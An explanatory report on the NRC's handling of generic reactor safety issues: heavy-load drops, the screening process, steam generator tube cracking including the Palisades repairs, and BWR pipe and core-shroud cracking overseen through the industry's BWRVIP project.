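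The calculation is a much weaker reason to stop looking for cheaper remedies, because it estimated the cost of only one remedy. It also left out BWRs, where cranes often carry loads across an upper floor with safety equipment underneath. The NRC later judged that load drops were generally more dangerous in BWRs than in PWRs, although five of the eight BWRs in the 1985 trial already had the better cranes.

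The issue arose again when plants began to run out of room for spent fuel and needed to move more of it into casks. The NRC (1996) reported that some licensees had moved or planned to move casks while their reactors were running. In April 1999, NRC staff proposed the issue again as GI-186 because they feared that plants following the 1985 letter were not doing enough.

The NRC's *Potential Risk and Consequences of Heavy Load Drops* summarizes the staff's later review of crane records from 1968 to 2002. Plants had dropped very heavy loads about once in every 18,000 lifts. Only 8 of the 74 plants that answered a 1996 bulletin had analyzed what a drop would do, and some of the information licensees had sent the NRC was wrong. All three drops of very heavy loads happened because the rigging (the slings and attachments below the hook) failed, so a better crane alone would have prevented none of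 them. This finding supports the 1985 decision about cranes, but it also casts doubt on the basic precautions Thompson had relied on, because those included standards for lifting equipment.

The staff made four recommendations, on rigging, crane standards, good practice and methods for analyzing drops. The NRC revised its guidance on slings and endorsed an industry standard for cranes. In 2007 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, announced a formal initiative that set out actions for every plant. The NRC endorsed the institute's methods in 2008, with some exceptions, and gave inspectors guidance on comparing plants' lifting procedures with their commitments. It closed GI-186 in January 2012 on the grounds that its staff had carried out all four recommendations.

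Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists ridiculed the decision. He pointed out that the NRC had sent licensees three regulatory issue summaries about heavy loads between 2005 and 2008, and that each contained the words "requires no action or written response". He is right that the second round imposed no new requirement, but the 1980 letter did request action, and inspectors could check the industry's later commitments. A better objection is that the NRC did not show that heavy lifts had become safer. Its reasons for closing the issue list the steps that it and the industry took, but include no drop rate for any year after 2002.

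### From ranking to screening

In June 1999 the NRC abandoned the four ranks. Under Management Directive 6.4, its internal directive on generic issues, a review panel decides whether an issue belongs in the program. Thadani (2000) reported in *Initial Screening of Candidate Generic Issue #186* that a panel had completed the screening of GI-186, an early case, under a draft of the directive. The panels still used risk and cost thresholds. They looked for issues that might involve adequate protection, a substantial gain in safety or an unnecessary burden on licensees.

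A company that applies for approval of a new reactor design must still propose solutions to the relevant unresolved safety issues and to issues ranked HIGH or MEDIUM under the old system. The NRC treats any issue that passes the newer screening and assessment as equivalent to one ranked HIGH.

The 1999 process had eight stages, from identification to closure. In 2007 the NRC decided that once it had identified a regulatory response to an issue, the program would hand the remaining work to the office responsible for that kind of facility. The NRC (2008) listed five stages: identification, acceptance review, screening, risk assessment and regulatory assessment. The 2015 version of the directive has three: screening, assessment and implementation. Under that version, the program also tracks an accepted issue until the NRC has verified the correction.

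A proposal must now meet seven criteria, and it leaves the program if it fails any of them at any point. One criterion rules out issues that need long research, which reverses the older approach to uncertainty. Before 1999, an issue could rank HIGH because its risk was unusually uncertain and might be large. Under the NRC directive of 2015, such an issue may have to leave the program, and managers choose whether to send it to another research division. This criterion has a practical basis, since research can keep an issue open for many years, as it did with GSI-191 on clogged sump strainers. But the problems engineers understand least now depend on other programs for attention.

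### An empty list

The program currently has no accepted issues. The NRC reported to Congress in its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* that there were no generic issues from April to September 2025. The NRC's *Generic Issues in Regulatory Office Implementation*, last updated on August 27, 2026, also lists none. One table in the catalog still lists GI-199, on earthquakes, and GI-204, on floods from failed dams, as open, but the table is evidently out of date.

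The reassuring explanation for the empty list is that the NRC has finished its work on every issue it accepted, which is plausible for an aging fleet. But the list would also be empty if several proposals were still under review, because since 2015 a proposal has become a generic issue only after it passes the assessment stage. Under the NRC's targets, that can be four and a half years after the proposal arrives.

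Plants may also share known defects when the list is empty, since other NRC programs may be handling them. Small problems may never reach the generic issues program. In May 2025 the NRC widened the use of a simplified process for settling issues of very low safety significance, so that its staff would spend less time on them. Suppose a weakness adds 1 in a million per year to a reactor's CDF. That looks negligible at one plant, but if all 94 reactors have it, the total is about 1 in 10,600 per year. If inspectors settle it separately at each plant, they may not notice the total.

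The number of proposals the NRC receives, and what happens to the ones it turns away, would be more informative than the number it accepts. The agency should have the records to compile those figures, because the directive requires a memorandum whenever a proposal leaves the program.

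## How was cracking in steam generator tubes brought under control?

Damage to steam generator tubes was among the NRC's first unresolved safety issues. Plants got it under control over about three decades, with cleaner water, better inspections and new generators made from a more resistant alloy. The NRC's current requirements came late in that period and closely follow a program the industry had already adopted.

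### What the tubes do

A steam generator can be 70 feet tall and weigh 800 tons. It holds 3,000 to 16,000 tubes, each about three-quarters of an inch across, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Steam Generator Tube Issues*. The tube walls are thin so that heat can pass through them easily. At the Palisades plant, they are 0.042 inches thick, a little thicker than a credit card.

The tube walls also serve as part of the containment. If a tube breaks, high-pressure primary water pours into the secondary side and raises the pressure there. Valves on the steam pipes may then open to the atmosphere, letting radioactive water and steam bypass the rest of the containment.

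The plant also loses cooling water. Water that leaves through a broken tube and an open steam valve never reaches the containment sump, so pumps can't return it to the core and the supply can run out.

To get a license, a company must show that a tube rupture would not expose people beyond the plant's fence to more radiation than the NRC allows. The standard analysis assumes one broken tube, but corrosion can weaken hundreds of tubes in the same way, so one accident might break several.

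### Four kinds of damage

In the early to mid-1970s, all but one US PWR had tubes of mill-annealed Alloy 600. "Mill-annealed" means the maker did not give the finished tubes a further heat treatment to help them resist corrosion.

The first problem with the tubes was thinning. Plants added phosphates to the secondary water to control its chemistry, and concentrated phosphate residues corroded the outside of the tubes. Changing the chemistry almost eliminated the thinning.

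Denting became the main concern in the mid-to-late 1970s. The tubes pass through holes in steel support plates. As the plates corroded, the corrosion products filled the gaps and squeezed the tubes. Denting caused over 80% of tube repairs in early 1977, when the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, formed an owners group to study steam generators. By the end of 1982, denting's share was under 4%, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

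Stress corrosion cracking proved harder to stop. Some cracks started on the inner surface of the tubes, which was in contact with the primary water, and others on the outer surface, often where impurities had concentrated in the crevices at the support plates. Bending the tubes and expanding their ends during manufacture left stresses in the metal, and denting added more. Stress corrosion also cracked stainless steel pipes in BWRs and, later, Alloy 600 nozzles in reactor vessel lids.

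The fourth kind of damage is wear, which happens when a tube vibrates against a support, a loose object or another tube. Wear does not depend on corrosion, so a better alloy does not prevent it.

### What inspectors can miss

Inspectors look for flaws by passing a probe through each tube. A coil in the probe carries an alternating current, which induces small circulating currents, called eddy currents, in the tube wall. A flaw disturbs these currents, and the instrument records the disturbance as a voltage. A bobbin coil scans the whole tube quickly. A rotating coil is slower but shows suspicious places in more detail.

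Dents, deposits and bends also produce signals, which can hide a crack. The signal's voltage is also a poor guide to depth for some cracks. According to *Issue 163*, the NRC's catalog entry on multiple tube leaks, inspectors could not accurately measure the depth of cracks on the outside of tubes at the support plates. In one set of safety calculations for these cracks, the NRC has licensees assume that an inspection finds only 60% of them.

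### The 40% rule

In 1978 the NRC listed tube damage as three tasks, A-3, A-4 and A-5, one for each company that designed PWRs. It resolved all three through a single program, which it described in a 1988 report.

The plants' technical specifications, the detailed operating limits in each license, already limited how deep a flaw could get. If a flaw reached 40% of the tube wall's thickness, the licensee usually had to repair the tube or plug both ends. A plugged tube no longer carries water, so it can't leak, but it can't transfer heat either. The 40% limit was meant to leave enough metal to prevent a burst, allowing for measurement error and further growth of the flaw before the next inspection.

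The rule assumed that a flaw thinned the wall evenly. That was reasonable for the damage of the early 1970s, but it made the rule too strict for many short cracks. The rule was also too weak in other ways. Plants sometimes inspected too few tubes to find flaws in time, and some flaws grew faster than the rule allowed for. When inspectors found a deep flaw, the licensee had to deal with the tube but did not have to check whether it had still been strong enough to survive an accident.

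### Judging cracks by voltage

In 1991 inspectors at Trojan, a PWR in Oregon, found widespread cracking on the outside of tubes at the support plates. Many other plants with Westinghouse generators then found the same thing. Because nobody could measure the depth of these cracks reliably, licensees had to assume that every one exceeded 40% of the wall thickness. Some plants faced plugging thousands of tubes, which could have ended a generator's life before a replacement was ready.

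The industry removed sample tubes and tested them. The cracks were short, lay within the 0.75-inch thickness of the support plate and often had sound metal between segments. Some tubes kept their required strength even though cracks went through the wall in places. Tubes whose cracks gave low-voltage signals also tended to be stronger and less likely to leak.

The NRC approved voltage limits for Trojan in 1992, and in August 1995 it explained in Generic Letter 95-05 how other plants could apply for them:

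- A tube could stay in service if its signal was no higher than 1 volt, or 2 volts for the larger tubes of seven-eighths of an inch.
- A tube above that limit could stay only if a rotating probe did not confirm the flaw.
- Above a higher limit, which each plant calculated from the burst tests, the licensee had to plug or repair the tube in any case.

The licensee also had to show that, if a main steam pipe broke, the chance of one or more tubes bursting was below 1%. This accident is the hardest test because the pressure outside the tubes suddenly drops. It could also move the support plates, which normally surround the cracks and keep the tubes from bulging.

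The NRC approved the method for 27 reactors. The evidence was weakest for leaks from the larger tubes, where voltage did not predict the leak rate well. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought licensees should not use voltage to predict leak rates in those tubes, although it agreed that the 2-volt limit was conservative. By 2009 only three reactors still had permission to use the method, because many of the others had replaced their steam generators.

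### Hopenfeld's dissent

Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to the voltage limits before the agency approved them. In December 1991 he filed a differing professional opinion, a formal dissent that the NRC has to review. He argued that inspectors could not reliably detect the cracks, so a broken steam pipe might make many tubes leak at once. The emergency cooling water would then drain out of the plant, he argued, and the core would melt with an open path around the containment. In June 1992 the NRC made his concern a generic issue, GSI-163.

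His estimate and the staff's differed mainly in what they assumed would happen after the first failure:

| | Hopenfeld | NRC staff |
|---|---|---|
| Events that suddenly lower pressure outside the tubes, per reactor per year | 1 in 10,000 | about 19 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the tubes then leak as much as a complete rupture | 100% | 5% or less |
| Chance that operators fail to prevent core damage | 100% | 0.1% |
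| Core damage from this cause, per reactor per year | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 11 million |

The staff's last figure is the product of the other three. The staff expected far more initial failures than Hopenfeld because they counted stuck valves and broken feedwater pipes as well as broken steam pipes. Their least certain number was the 0.1% failure rate for operators, which applied to a single ruptured tube. If several tubes ruptured and operators failed 10% of the time, the result would be about 1 in 110,000, which is a hundred times the staff's estimate but still well below Hopenfeld's.

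A panel of the advisory committee reviewed the dissent and reported in February 2001. It supported the voltage limits and saw no need for immediate action, but it agreed with Hopenfeld that some questions needed more work. Cracks can grow slowly until they join and then grow very quickly, so the panel wanted the NRC to watch for growth that differed from predictions. It also asked for a more rigorous analysis of how one failure might cause others.

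Later NRC research found that the shaking from a broken steam pipe would hardly affect existing cracks, and that a jet from one leaking tube was unlikely to cut through a neighboring tube. In 2009 the agency concluded that Hopenfeld's concerns were "not substantiated" and closed the issue, with the committee's agreement.

The research counters his claim that a chain of tube failures was likely. But the NRC also relied on requirements that plants had adopted between 2005 and 2007, so its decision is better evidence about the tubes of 2009 than about those of 1991. One of the panel's sharpest criticisms was that it had found no persuasive argument that tubes would stay intact in some accidents where the core was already overheating and the primary system was still at high pressure. The NRC handled that question outside GSI-163 because any remedy would probably involve accident procedures instead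 of tube inspections.

### From a planned rule to an industry program

The NRC planned to replace the old inspection requirements with a rule. It dropped that plan in 1997, after an analysis indicated that a rule was unnecessary, and began drafting a generic letter instead. That December, the Nuclear Energy Institute told the agency that all PWR licensees had agreed among themselves to follow the institute's new guidelines, NEI 97-06. The guidelines were similar to the NRC's draft, so the agency put its letter on hold.

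Under NEI 97-06, a licensee had to show that its tubes were strong and leak-tight enough, in addition to inspecting them and plugging the defective ones. Plants put the basic program into practice in 1999 and 2000, while the NRC and the industry were still working on binding requirements.

### Indian Point 2

At 7:17 p.m. on February 15, 2000, operators at Indian Point 2, a PWR north of New York City, noticed an increasing leak in a steam generator while the reactor was at full power. They declared an alert at 7:29 and shut the reactor down a minute later. A tube had cracked from the inside and was leaking about 150 gallons a minute, according to the NRC's *Indian Point Unit 2 Steam Generator Tube Failure*. Equipment faults and problems with procedures and operators' actions delayed the cooldown, and the alert lasted about 24 hours. The radioactive release was minor.

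The owner, Consolidated Edison, had inspected the tubes in 1997 and detected a crack of the same type, signs of denting and strong interference in the eddy-current signals. The NRC found that the company had failed to act on these warnings and had left cracked tubes in service. The plant had therefore run with a much smaller safety margin and a higher chance of a tube rupture, Nuclear Engineering International reported from the agency's review.

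The NRC's inspector general found that both the agency and the company had failed to adequately review information they already held, according to a summary by the campaign group Public Citizen, *Inspector General Condemns Nuclear Agency Safety Evaluation* (2000). The agency also examined its own oversight in the *Indian Point 2 Steam Generator Tube Failure Lessons-Learned Report* (Newberry, Donoghue and colleagues, 2000), which it said contained recommendations for both the agency and the industry (NRC, 2000).

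Other plants first learned of this from the NRC's *Information Notice 2000-09* (2000). That November, the NRC issued a regulatory issue summary on ten problems it had found while reviewing tubes at several plants.

### The limits in force

In May 2005 the NRC approved a template for new technical specifications based on the industry program. In January 2006 it sent PWR licensees Generic Letter 2006-01, and all of them applied to change their licenses. The new requirements were in place at all their plants by September 30, 2007. Because licensees had adopted the requirements voluntarily, the NRC did not have to justify a backfit, but they still became binding parts of the licenses.

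| What the licensee must control | Limit |
|---|---|
| Strength in normal full-power operation | Each tube can withstand 3 times the pressure difference across its wall |
| Strength in a design-basis accident | Each tube can withstand 1.4 times the accident's pressure difference |
| Leakage in an accident | No more than the plant's safety analysis assumes (0.3 gallons a minute at Palisades) |
| Leakage while running | Typically 150 gallons a day from any one generator |
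| Depth of a flaw | Plug or repair at 40% of the wall, unless the NRC has approved another limit |

If the pressure difference across a tube is 1,300 pounds per square inch in normal operation and 2,500 after a steam pipe breaks, the tube must withstand 3,900 pounds per square inch to meet the first limit and 3,500 to meet the second. The first limit is therefore stricter in this case. The leak at Indian Point 2 was equivalent to 216,000 gallons a day, or 1,440 times the typical leakage limit for a running plant.

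At each inspection, the licensee first checks whether the tubes have met the strength and leakage limits up to that point, using the inspection results and, for doubtful tubes, pressure tests inside the generator. It then estimates how far flaws will grow and sets the next inspection early enough to keep the tubes within the limits. The licensee must report any failure to meet the limits.

This approach caught two failures before it became mandatory. In fall 2002, pressure tests at Comanche Peak 1 in Texas and Oconee 2 in South Carolina revealed tubes that were too weak. Earlier inspections had missed the flaws, but the plants found them before a tube ruptured.

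Tube ruptures and shutdowns forced by leaks have become much rarer since the 1970s. Both fell sharply even at plants that kept their mill-annealed tubes, which continued to crack. The NRC credits better inspections and management for much of that improvement. Water chemistry also improved over the same period, so it is hard to measure how much each change contributed.

### A better alloy

In 1980, Surry 2 in Virginia became the first US plant to replace its steam generators. Its new tubes were still Alloy 600, but the maker had heat-treated them to resist cracking. The new support plates also touched each tube at only four narrow points, which left less room for impurities to concentrate, according to the NRC.

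Since 1989 most replacement steam generators have had tubes made of heat-treated Alloy 690. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the alloy contains about 30% chromium, twice as much as Alloy 600. By the end of 2004, 30 reactors had 577,070 of these tubes. Licensees had plugged only 333, about two-thirds of them before the generators entered service, and the NRC knew of no corrosion or cracking. By September 2025, 46 US PWRs, nearly three-quarters of the total, used the alloy, and their licensees had found no stress corrosion cracks in it.

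That is strong evidence, since the oldest of these tubes have been in use for more than 35 years. In 2021, it led the NRC to approve longer intervals between inspections. But the newer tubes can still wear out, as they did at San Onofre in California.

Southern California Edison had recently replaced the steam generators in both reactors at its San Onofre plant. In January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 leaked a small amount of radioactive water, and inspectors then found unexpected wear in both units. In Unit 3 the fast-moving steam had made tubes vibrate and rub against each other, which the designers had not predicted. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013.

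NRC rules let licensees make some design changes without prior approval if they review them first. An early NRC inspection concluded that the company had reviewed the generator changes appropriately, according to Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report*. The agency's later study of the case found problems with such reviews, and the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* for 2016 include a summary on the subject.

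### Palisades

Palisades, the Michigan plant that Holtec is trying to restart, replaced its steam generators in 1990, but the 16,438 tubes in the new ones are mill-annealed Alloy 600. When the plant closed in May 2022, its owner skipped the usual inspection because it did not expect to run the reactor again.

In 2024, Holtec inspected the tubes and found 1,163 cracks on the outside of the tubes at the tube supports, up from 4 reported in 2020, according to NRC project manager Poole (2024) in *Summary of Conference Call Regarding Steam Generator Tube Inspections*. The final count for all types of damage was 1,466 flaws in 1,039 tubes (Poole, 2025, *Summary of Second Conference Call Regarding Steam Generator Tube Inspections*).

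Cracks may have grown while the generators stood idle, or the 2020 inspection may have missed many of them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Reauthorization of Power Operations* (2025) raised the possibility of growth during the shutdown because nobody had controlled the water chemistry for part of that time. NRC staff asked Holtec to recheck the 2020 count because it "seemed off". Which explanation is correct affects how fast engineers should expect the remaining cracks to grow.

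Holtec pressure-tested 22 suspect tubes, including one with a crack an estimated 91% of the way through the wall. None leaked or burst. The cracked tubes still needed repair, but plugging them all would have exceeded the design limit for one of the generators. Holtec instead installed 2,971 sleeves in 732 tubes. A sleeve is a short Alloy 690 tube that fits inside the damaged one and holds the pressure in its place. Holtec installed about 70% of the sleeves as a precaution, at places with no known crack. It also unplugged and reused 275 tubes, so the total number of plugged tubes rose only from 1,159 to 1,167.

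The NRC approved the repair in October 2025, after Holtec had finished it. The Washington Examiner's *Federal regulators clear pathway for shuttered Michigan nuclear plant to restart* reported that opponents had objected to Holtec doing the work before approval. They had petitioned the agency in July to stop it, and NRC staff were still evaluating the petition in March 2026 (Galvin 2026, *Third Status Update on the NRC Staff Evaluation*). Holtec could not use the sleeved generators without approval, so the early work risked the company's money more than public safety.

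*Issuance of Amendment No. 281 Regarding a Change to Technical Specifications* (Poole, 2025) gives the conditions of the approval. Each sleeve may stay in service for ten years. Holtec must inspect every sleeved tube by the end of the first refueling shutdown after restart, and at least half of them at each later one. The sleeve's maker had installed this design 6,007 times in other kinds of heat exchanger and tested it for steam generator conditions.

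The forecast of crack growth is a weaker point. Blind (2025), a critic of the restart, objected to Holtec's use of a "95/50" standard, a limit meant to cover 95% of cases, with 50% confidence that it does. NRC rules allow this, but Blind argued that it leaves too little margin for generators in such poor condition. The advisory committee did not oppose the restart, but it urged inspectors to be especially watchful during the first operating cycle and to examine any increase in leakage closely. Holtec's final forecast became public in March 2026. The reactor was still shut down at the end of November, so the repaired tubes had not yet been exposed to normal operating temperature and pressure.

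## Why did boiling-water reactors crack, and why did industry run the repair program?

The stainless steel in boiling-water reactors cracked because welding had weakened it and left it under tension, and because the hot water inside the reactors contained oxygen. Cracks turned up in small pipes from 1965, in the largest US pipes in 1982 and in the structure around the core in the early 1990s. The NRC led the response to the pipe cracks with bulletins, orders and generic letters. The utilities formed a project in 1994 to deal with cracking in the parts inside the reactor vessel, and it still writes the inspection and repair guidelines for US boiling-water reactors.

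### How a weld starts a crack

Engineers call the problem intergranular stress corrosion cracking, because the cracks follow the boundaries between the grains of the metal. The NRC's *Pipe Cracking in U.S. BWRs* explains how the three necessary conditions came together:

1. Stainless steel resists corrosion because it contains more than 12% chromium, which combines with oxygen to form a thin protective film.
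2. Welding heats the metal beside the joint. As that metal cools slowly from about 820 to 520°C, carbon in the steel combines with chromium at the grain boundaries.
3. The metal next to each boundary is left with less than 12% chromium, which is too little to maintain the film. Steel in this state is "sensitized".
4. The weld shrinks as it cools and pulls on the metal around it. The tension on the pipe's inner surface can be close to the level at which the steel permanently stretches, and it helps to rupture the film.
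5. Radiation splits some of the reactor water and releases oxygen. The oxygen attacks the weakened boundaries, and impurities such as chlorides and sulfates speed up the attack.

The time to the first crack depends on how severe each condition is, so laboratory tests were a poor guide to when a particular weld would crack.

### Removing one of the three conditions

Replacing a pipe with a low-carbon steel such as 316NG removes the susceptible metal, because the new steel contains too little carbon to tie up much of the chromium. Heating a finished weld to about 1,100°C and cooling it quickly also works. The heat dissolves the chromium compounds, and the fast cooling keeps them from forming again. But the NRC does not consider any steel in this family resistant where a crevice is exposed to reactor water.

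Stress improvement keeps the original metal and removes the tension. In one method, induction coils heat the outside of the pipe while the inside stays cooler. The hot outer layer expands and permanently stretches the inner layer, which ends up in compression when the pipe cools. In another method, a hydraulic tool squeezes the pipe about two inches from the weld. Plants had used the squeezing method on 532 welds by about 1990, and the NRC knew of no later cracks in them, but inspectors found small cracks in a few of the heated welds. They may have missed these cracks before the treatment, or the treatment may have failed on joints with complicated shapes.

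Hydrogen water chemistry changes the third condition by adding hydrogen, which combines with the dissolved oxygen. In tests in Sweden and at Dresden 2 in Illinois, cutting oxygen from 200 parts per billion to about 20 could stop cracks from growing. The hydrogen also sends more radioactive nitrogen out with the steam, which raised radiation around the steam system by a factor of up to eight. Plants later reduced the amount of hydrogen they needed by coating surfaces with platinum, which helps hydrogen and oxygen combine there. According to the EPRI Journal, operators now apply the coating by injecting a platinum compound through the feedwater piping.

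Engineers judge whether the water is protective by the metal's electrochemical potential, which is the voltage between the metal and a standard reference electrode. Oxygen raises the potential and hydrogen lowers it. The NRC's *Intergranular Stress Corrosion Cracking of BWR Core Shrouds and Other Internal Components* gives a threshold of −0.230 volts, at or below which cracks grow slowly.

### From small pipes to large ones

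The first known crack leaked during a pressure test at Dresden 1 in December 1965. By September 1974, plant owners had found cracks at six US BWRs, all in pipes no more than 8 inches across. In July 1977 the NRC published NUREG-0313, its guidance on choosing pipe materials and inspecting the susceptible ones. The NRC judged that a crack was extremely unlikely to grow into a serious safety hazard.

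In June 1978, a leak at Duane Arnold, a BWR in Iowa, weakened that confidence. It ran at about 3 gallons a minute for some three days before the staff traced it to one of eight short pieces connecting the 10-inch pipes to the reactor vessel. All eight had cracks running almost completely around the inside, typically through 50% to 75% of the wall. Engineers had expected a pipe to leak noticeably long before it could break, but a deep crack all the way around may give much less warning.

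In 1982 the owner of Nine Mile Point 1 in New York found cracks in the plant's large recirculation pipes, which carry water from the reactor vessel to pumps and back. The NRC sent an information notice to all BWR licensees that September. It then issued a bulletin asking nine plants to inspect a sample of welds, and a second in March 1983 that covered 14 more units. Inspectors first had to show that they could find real cracks with ultrasound in pipe cut from Nine Mile Point, and they passed if they found four out of five.

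The results varied widely, as these examples from the NRC history show:

| Plant | Recirculation welds inspected | Cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Mile Point 1 | 62 | 53 (85%) |
| Vermont Yankee | 58 | 33 (57%) |
| Peach Bottom 2 | 91 | 19 (21%) |
| Quad Cities 2 | 106 | 20 (19%) |
| Monticello | 106 | 6 (6%) |
| Oyster Creek | 31 | 0 |

The NRC had no clear explanation for why results differed between plants. Given these differences, a good result at one plant did not show that another was sound, even if both had the same steel and designer. In August 1983 the agency ordered five more plants to inspect as soon as practical. It concluded in *Inspections of BWR Stainless Steel Piping* (1984), also known as Generic Letter 84-11, that every operating BWR needed repeated inspections.

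The industry was already taking over part of the work. A July 1984 agreement among the NRC, the BWR Owners Group and EPRI allowed only inspectors who had qualified at EPRI's center in North Carolina to carry out these examinations.

### Sorting the welds

Generic Letter 88-01 replaced the 1984 letter and turned the lessons into a lasting schedule. It also carried out the plan for Issue 86, the entry for BWR pipe cracking in the NRC catalog of generic issues. In the letter, the NRC (1988) required licensees to state their plans under oath and sorted welds into seven categories:

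| Category | Condition of the weld | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| A | Resistant material | 25% every 10 years |
| B | Susceptible; stress improvement within 2 years of startup | 50% every 10 years |
| C | Susceptible; later stress improvement | All within 2 refueling cycles, then all every 10 years |
| D | Susceptible; no stress improvement | All every 2 refueling cycles |
| E | Cracked; reinforced or treated | 50% at the next refueling, then all every 2 cycles |
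| F | Cracked; inadequate repair or none | All at every refueling |
| G | Susceptible; never inspected | All at the next refueling |

The inspection schedule gave owners a financial reason to replace pipes. With 18-month refueling cycles, 100 welds in category D needed about 333 inspections in ten years, while 100 in category A needed 25. If a sample from category A, B or C contained a crack, the licensee also had to inspect a second sample of about the same size. If the second sample contained a crack too, the licensee had to inspect the whole category.

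A licensee that wanted to run with an unrepaired crack had to calculate its growth. The NRC's formula was:

growth in inches per hour = 3.59 × 10⁻⁸ × K^2.161

K, in ksi√in, measures how strongly the load is concentrated at the crack's tip. At a K of 25, the crack would deepen by about a third of an inch in a year of continuous operation.

Most owners repaired their cracked welds instead, usually with an overlay, a band of crack-resistant weld metal around the outside of the pipe. The standard design can carry the load even if a crack runs through the full thickness of the original pipe and all the way around it.

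The backfit rule limited the NRC's response in one respect. An expert group had recommended lowering the leak rate at which a plant must shut down from 5 gallons a minute to 3. The NRC staff decided they could not justify the change under the rule, so they kept the 5-gallon limit. They also called for a shutdown if leakage rose by more than 2 gallons a minute within 24 hours.

By late 1999, owners had found cracks in large pipes at 20 or more US BWRs and had replaced some or all of the recirculation piping at 12, and new reports of cracking had become rare. The NRC suggested that reports had declined because owners had replaced the worst pipes, the most vulnerable welds had cracked early, and treatment had protected the rest. It did not determine how much each factor contributed.

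### Cracks around the core

The core shroud is a stainless steel cylinder inside the reactor vessel. It directs water up through the core and keeps the fuel aligned so that control rods can enter. In most designs, it also helps keep the core covered with water after a pipe break. In 1990, General Electric reported a cracked shroud at a reactor overseas and recommended visual inspections at plants with similar steel.

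In July 1993 inspectors found extensive cracks at Brunswick 1 in North Carolina. The owner cautiously estimated that one crack ran almost all the way around the shroud, and metal samples indicated that it could be more than 1.4 inches deep. The owner installed clamps to carry the load in place of two cracked welds.

The BWR Owners Group then advised plants to concentrate on the upper welds. That spring, inspectors at Dresden 3 and Quad Cities 1 found cracks around the full circumference of a lower weld, where the group's guidance gave no reason to expect them. A complete break low in the shroud is also harder to notice, because the weight above it may keep the gap too small to affect the reactor's readings.

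The NRC responded with *Intergranular Stress Corrosion Cracking of Core Shrouds in Boiling Water Reactors* (1994), also known as Generic Letter 94-03, which asked the operator of every BWR with a core shroud to inspect it by the next refueling shutdown. The agency skipped public comment because the matter was urgent, and it used the compliance exception to avoid a full cost-benefit analysis. It did not ask operators to shut down their plants immediately. A cracked shroud would cause harm only if a large steam or recirculation pipe also broke, which had never happened at an operating plant.

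The owner of Dresden 3 and Quad Cities 1 wanted to run both for another 24 months before repairing them. The NRC did its own calculation, starting from a crack 1.3 inches deep and growing by 0.00005 inches an hour, and allowed 15 months. At that rate, the crack would be about 1.85 inches deep after 15 months and 2.2 inches after 24. Shroud plates are 1.5 to 2 inches thick, so the crack could have gone through the wall within 24 months. Running for 15 months was acceptable because the loads on a shroud are low enough for a thin layer of sound metal to carry.

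### The utilities' own project

In June 1994 utility executives formed the BWR Vessel and Internals Project (BWRVIP), which EPRI manages. The NRC had encouraged the industry to find cracks before they became a safety concern and to agree on repair methods in advance. The utilities also wanted cost-effective remedies. Each of the project's first five committees had two heads, a senior executive and an engineer, so that the people who approved the budgets also knew the technical case.

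The project sent the NRC its first shroud guidelines within about three months. The guidelines sorted plants into three groups by their steel, operating time and water purity, and 22 of 36 reactors fell into the most susceptible group. At first the project proposed that these plants inspect only enough of each weld to prove that enough sound metal remained. The NRC staff found this too narrow to show how far the cracks extended. In April 1995 the project extended its advice to every accessible part of the main horizontal welds, and the staff accepted the change that June.

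Later guidelines have followed a similar process. Utility engineers and EPRI staff draft a report, the project's executives approve it, and the NRC reviews it and may accept only part. When the project proposed new inspection schedules for the welds covered by the 1988 letter, the NRC accepted them with modifications but rejected the industry's method of crediting plants for hydrogen. The NRC listed its exceptions to a repair guideline, BWRVIP-58, and asked the project to say within 90 days how it would revise the report.

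Membership is voluntary, but US members committed themselves in letters to the NRC in 1997 to follow the guidelines. EPRI's *BWRVIP-94, Revision 4* (2020) makes having a program "mandatory" and most of its elements "needed", which means that a plant should adopt them unless it can justify an alternative. A plant that deviates must document its reasons, report the deviation and keep the record. The commitments become firmer when a plant renews its license, because the NRC guidance in EPRI Nuclear LTO Wiki's *XI.M9 (NUREG-2191 R0)* relies on BWRVIP documents that NRC staff have approved.

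The project also has a procedure for unexpected findings. Plants share them, and the project assesses whether other plants could be affected and can then change the inspections at all of them. In December 2007, for example, the project's chairman wrote to members' executives with a new "needed" requirement and copied the NRC (Libra, 2007).

### Should the industry write its own guidelines?

The best argument for letting the industry run the program is that plant owners have the evidence. A single plant inspects its shroud only occasionally, but the fleet produces results every year. Together, those results show which welds crack and how fast. The owners also pay for additional tests. According to the NRC, EPRI's tests of steel from parts removed from reactors suggested that an earlier guideline might have overestimated the toughness of irradiated steel. The industry reported this problem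 with its own guidance and submitted a correction. The industry can also act faster than the NRC, which took two years to finish reviewing that correction.

The main objection to an industry-run program is that the companies that write the guidelines also pay for the inspections. They have good reason to find serious cracks, which can destroy an expensive plant, but every inspection they drop saves time and money. The narrow proposal of 1994 is an example of this conflict of interest. The NRC's staff knew enough to reject it, which is evidence that the arrangement can work.

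Outsiders have less chance to object. The public version of the shroud guideline, EPRI's *BWRVIP-76NP-A* (2009), omits proprietary information, and the full report is available only under license. In 2025 EPRI asked the NRC to withhold parts of other reports, including explanations of why some revisions did not need the agency's approval.

Those revisions are the most debatable part of the system. Since 2017, NEI 03-08, the industry's guideline on materials problems, has let its programs adopt some changes without NRC approval if the effect on risk is negligible or regulators have accepted something similar. According to *NEI 03-08 Industry Materials Initiative* (Lunceford, 2025), a program cannot use this process to end all inspections of a location that plants used to inspect periodically, or to rely on a new judgment that a part matters less to safety. It must also notify the NRC each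 year. BWRVIP was the only EPRI program to have used the process by June 2025, and it had begun to send the NRC its full reasoning instead of a summary.

The NRC approves a guideline separately from a plant's request to use it. When the Tennessee Valley Authority asked to follow a guideline that BWRVIP had revised in this way, the NRC staff asked for more information before deciding. The staff can make this check only when a plant needs permission, so changes that reduce inspections are the hardest to justify exempting from review.

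### The project in 2025 and 2026

In *Boiling Water Reactor Vessel and Internals Project (BWRVIP) Report*, Rosenwald and Palm (2026) told the NRC in June that every US BWR belonged to the project and that the average member reactor worldwide was 41 years old. Inspectors were finding minor growth in shroud cracks, within the rates that the guidelines assume, and nothing in the previous year had triggered the procedure for unexpected findings. This is the project's own account, but the NRC can check its specific results against plants' inspection reports.

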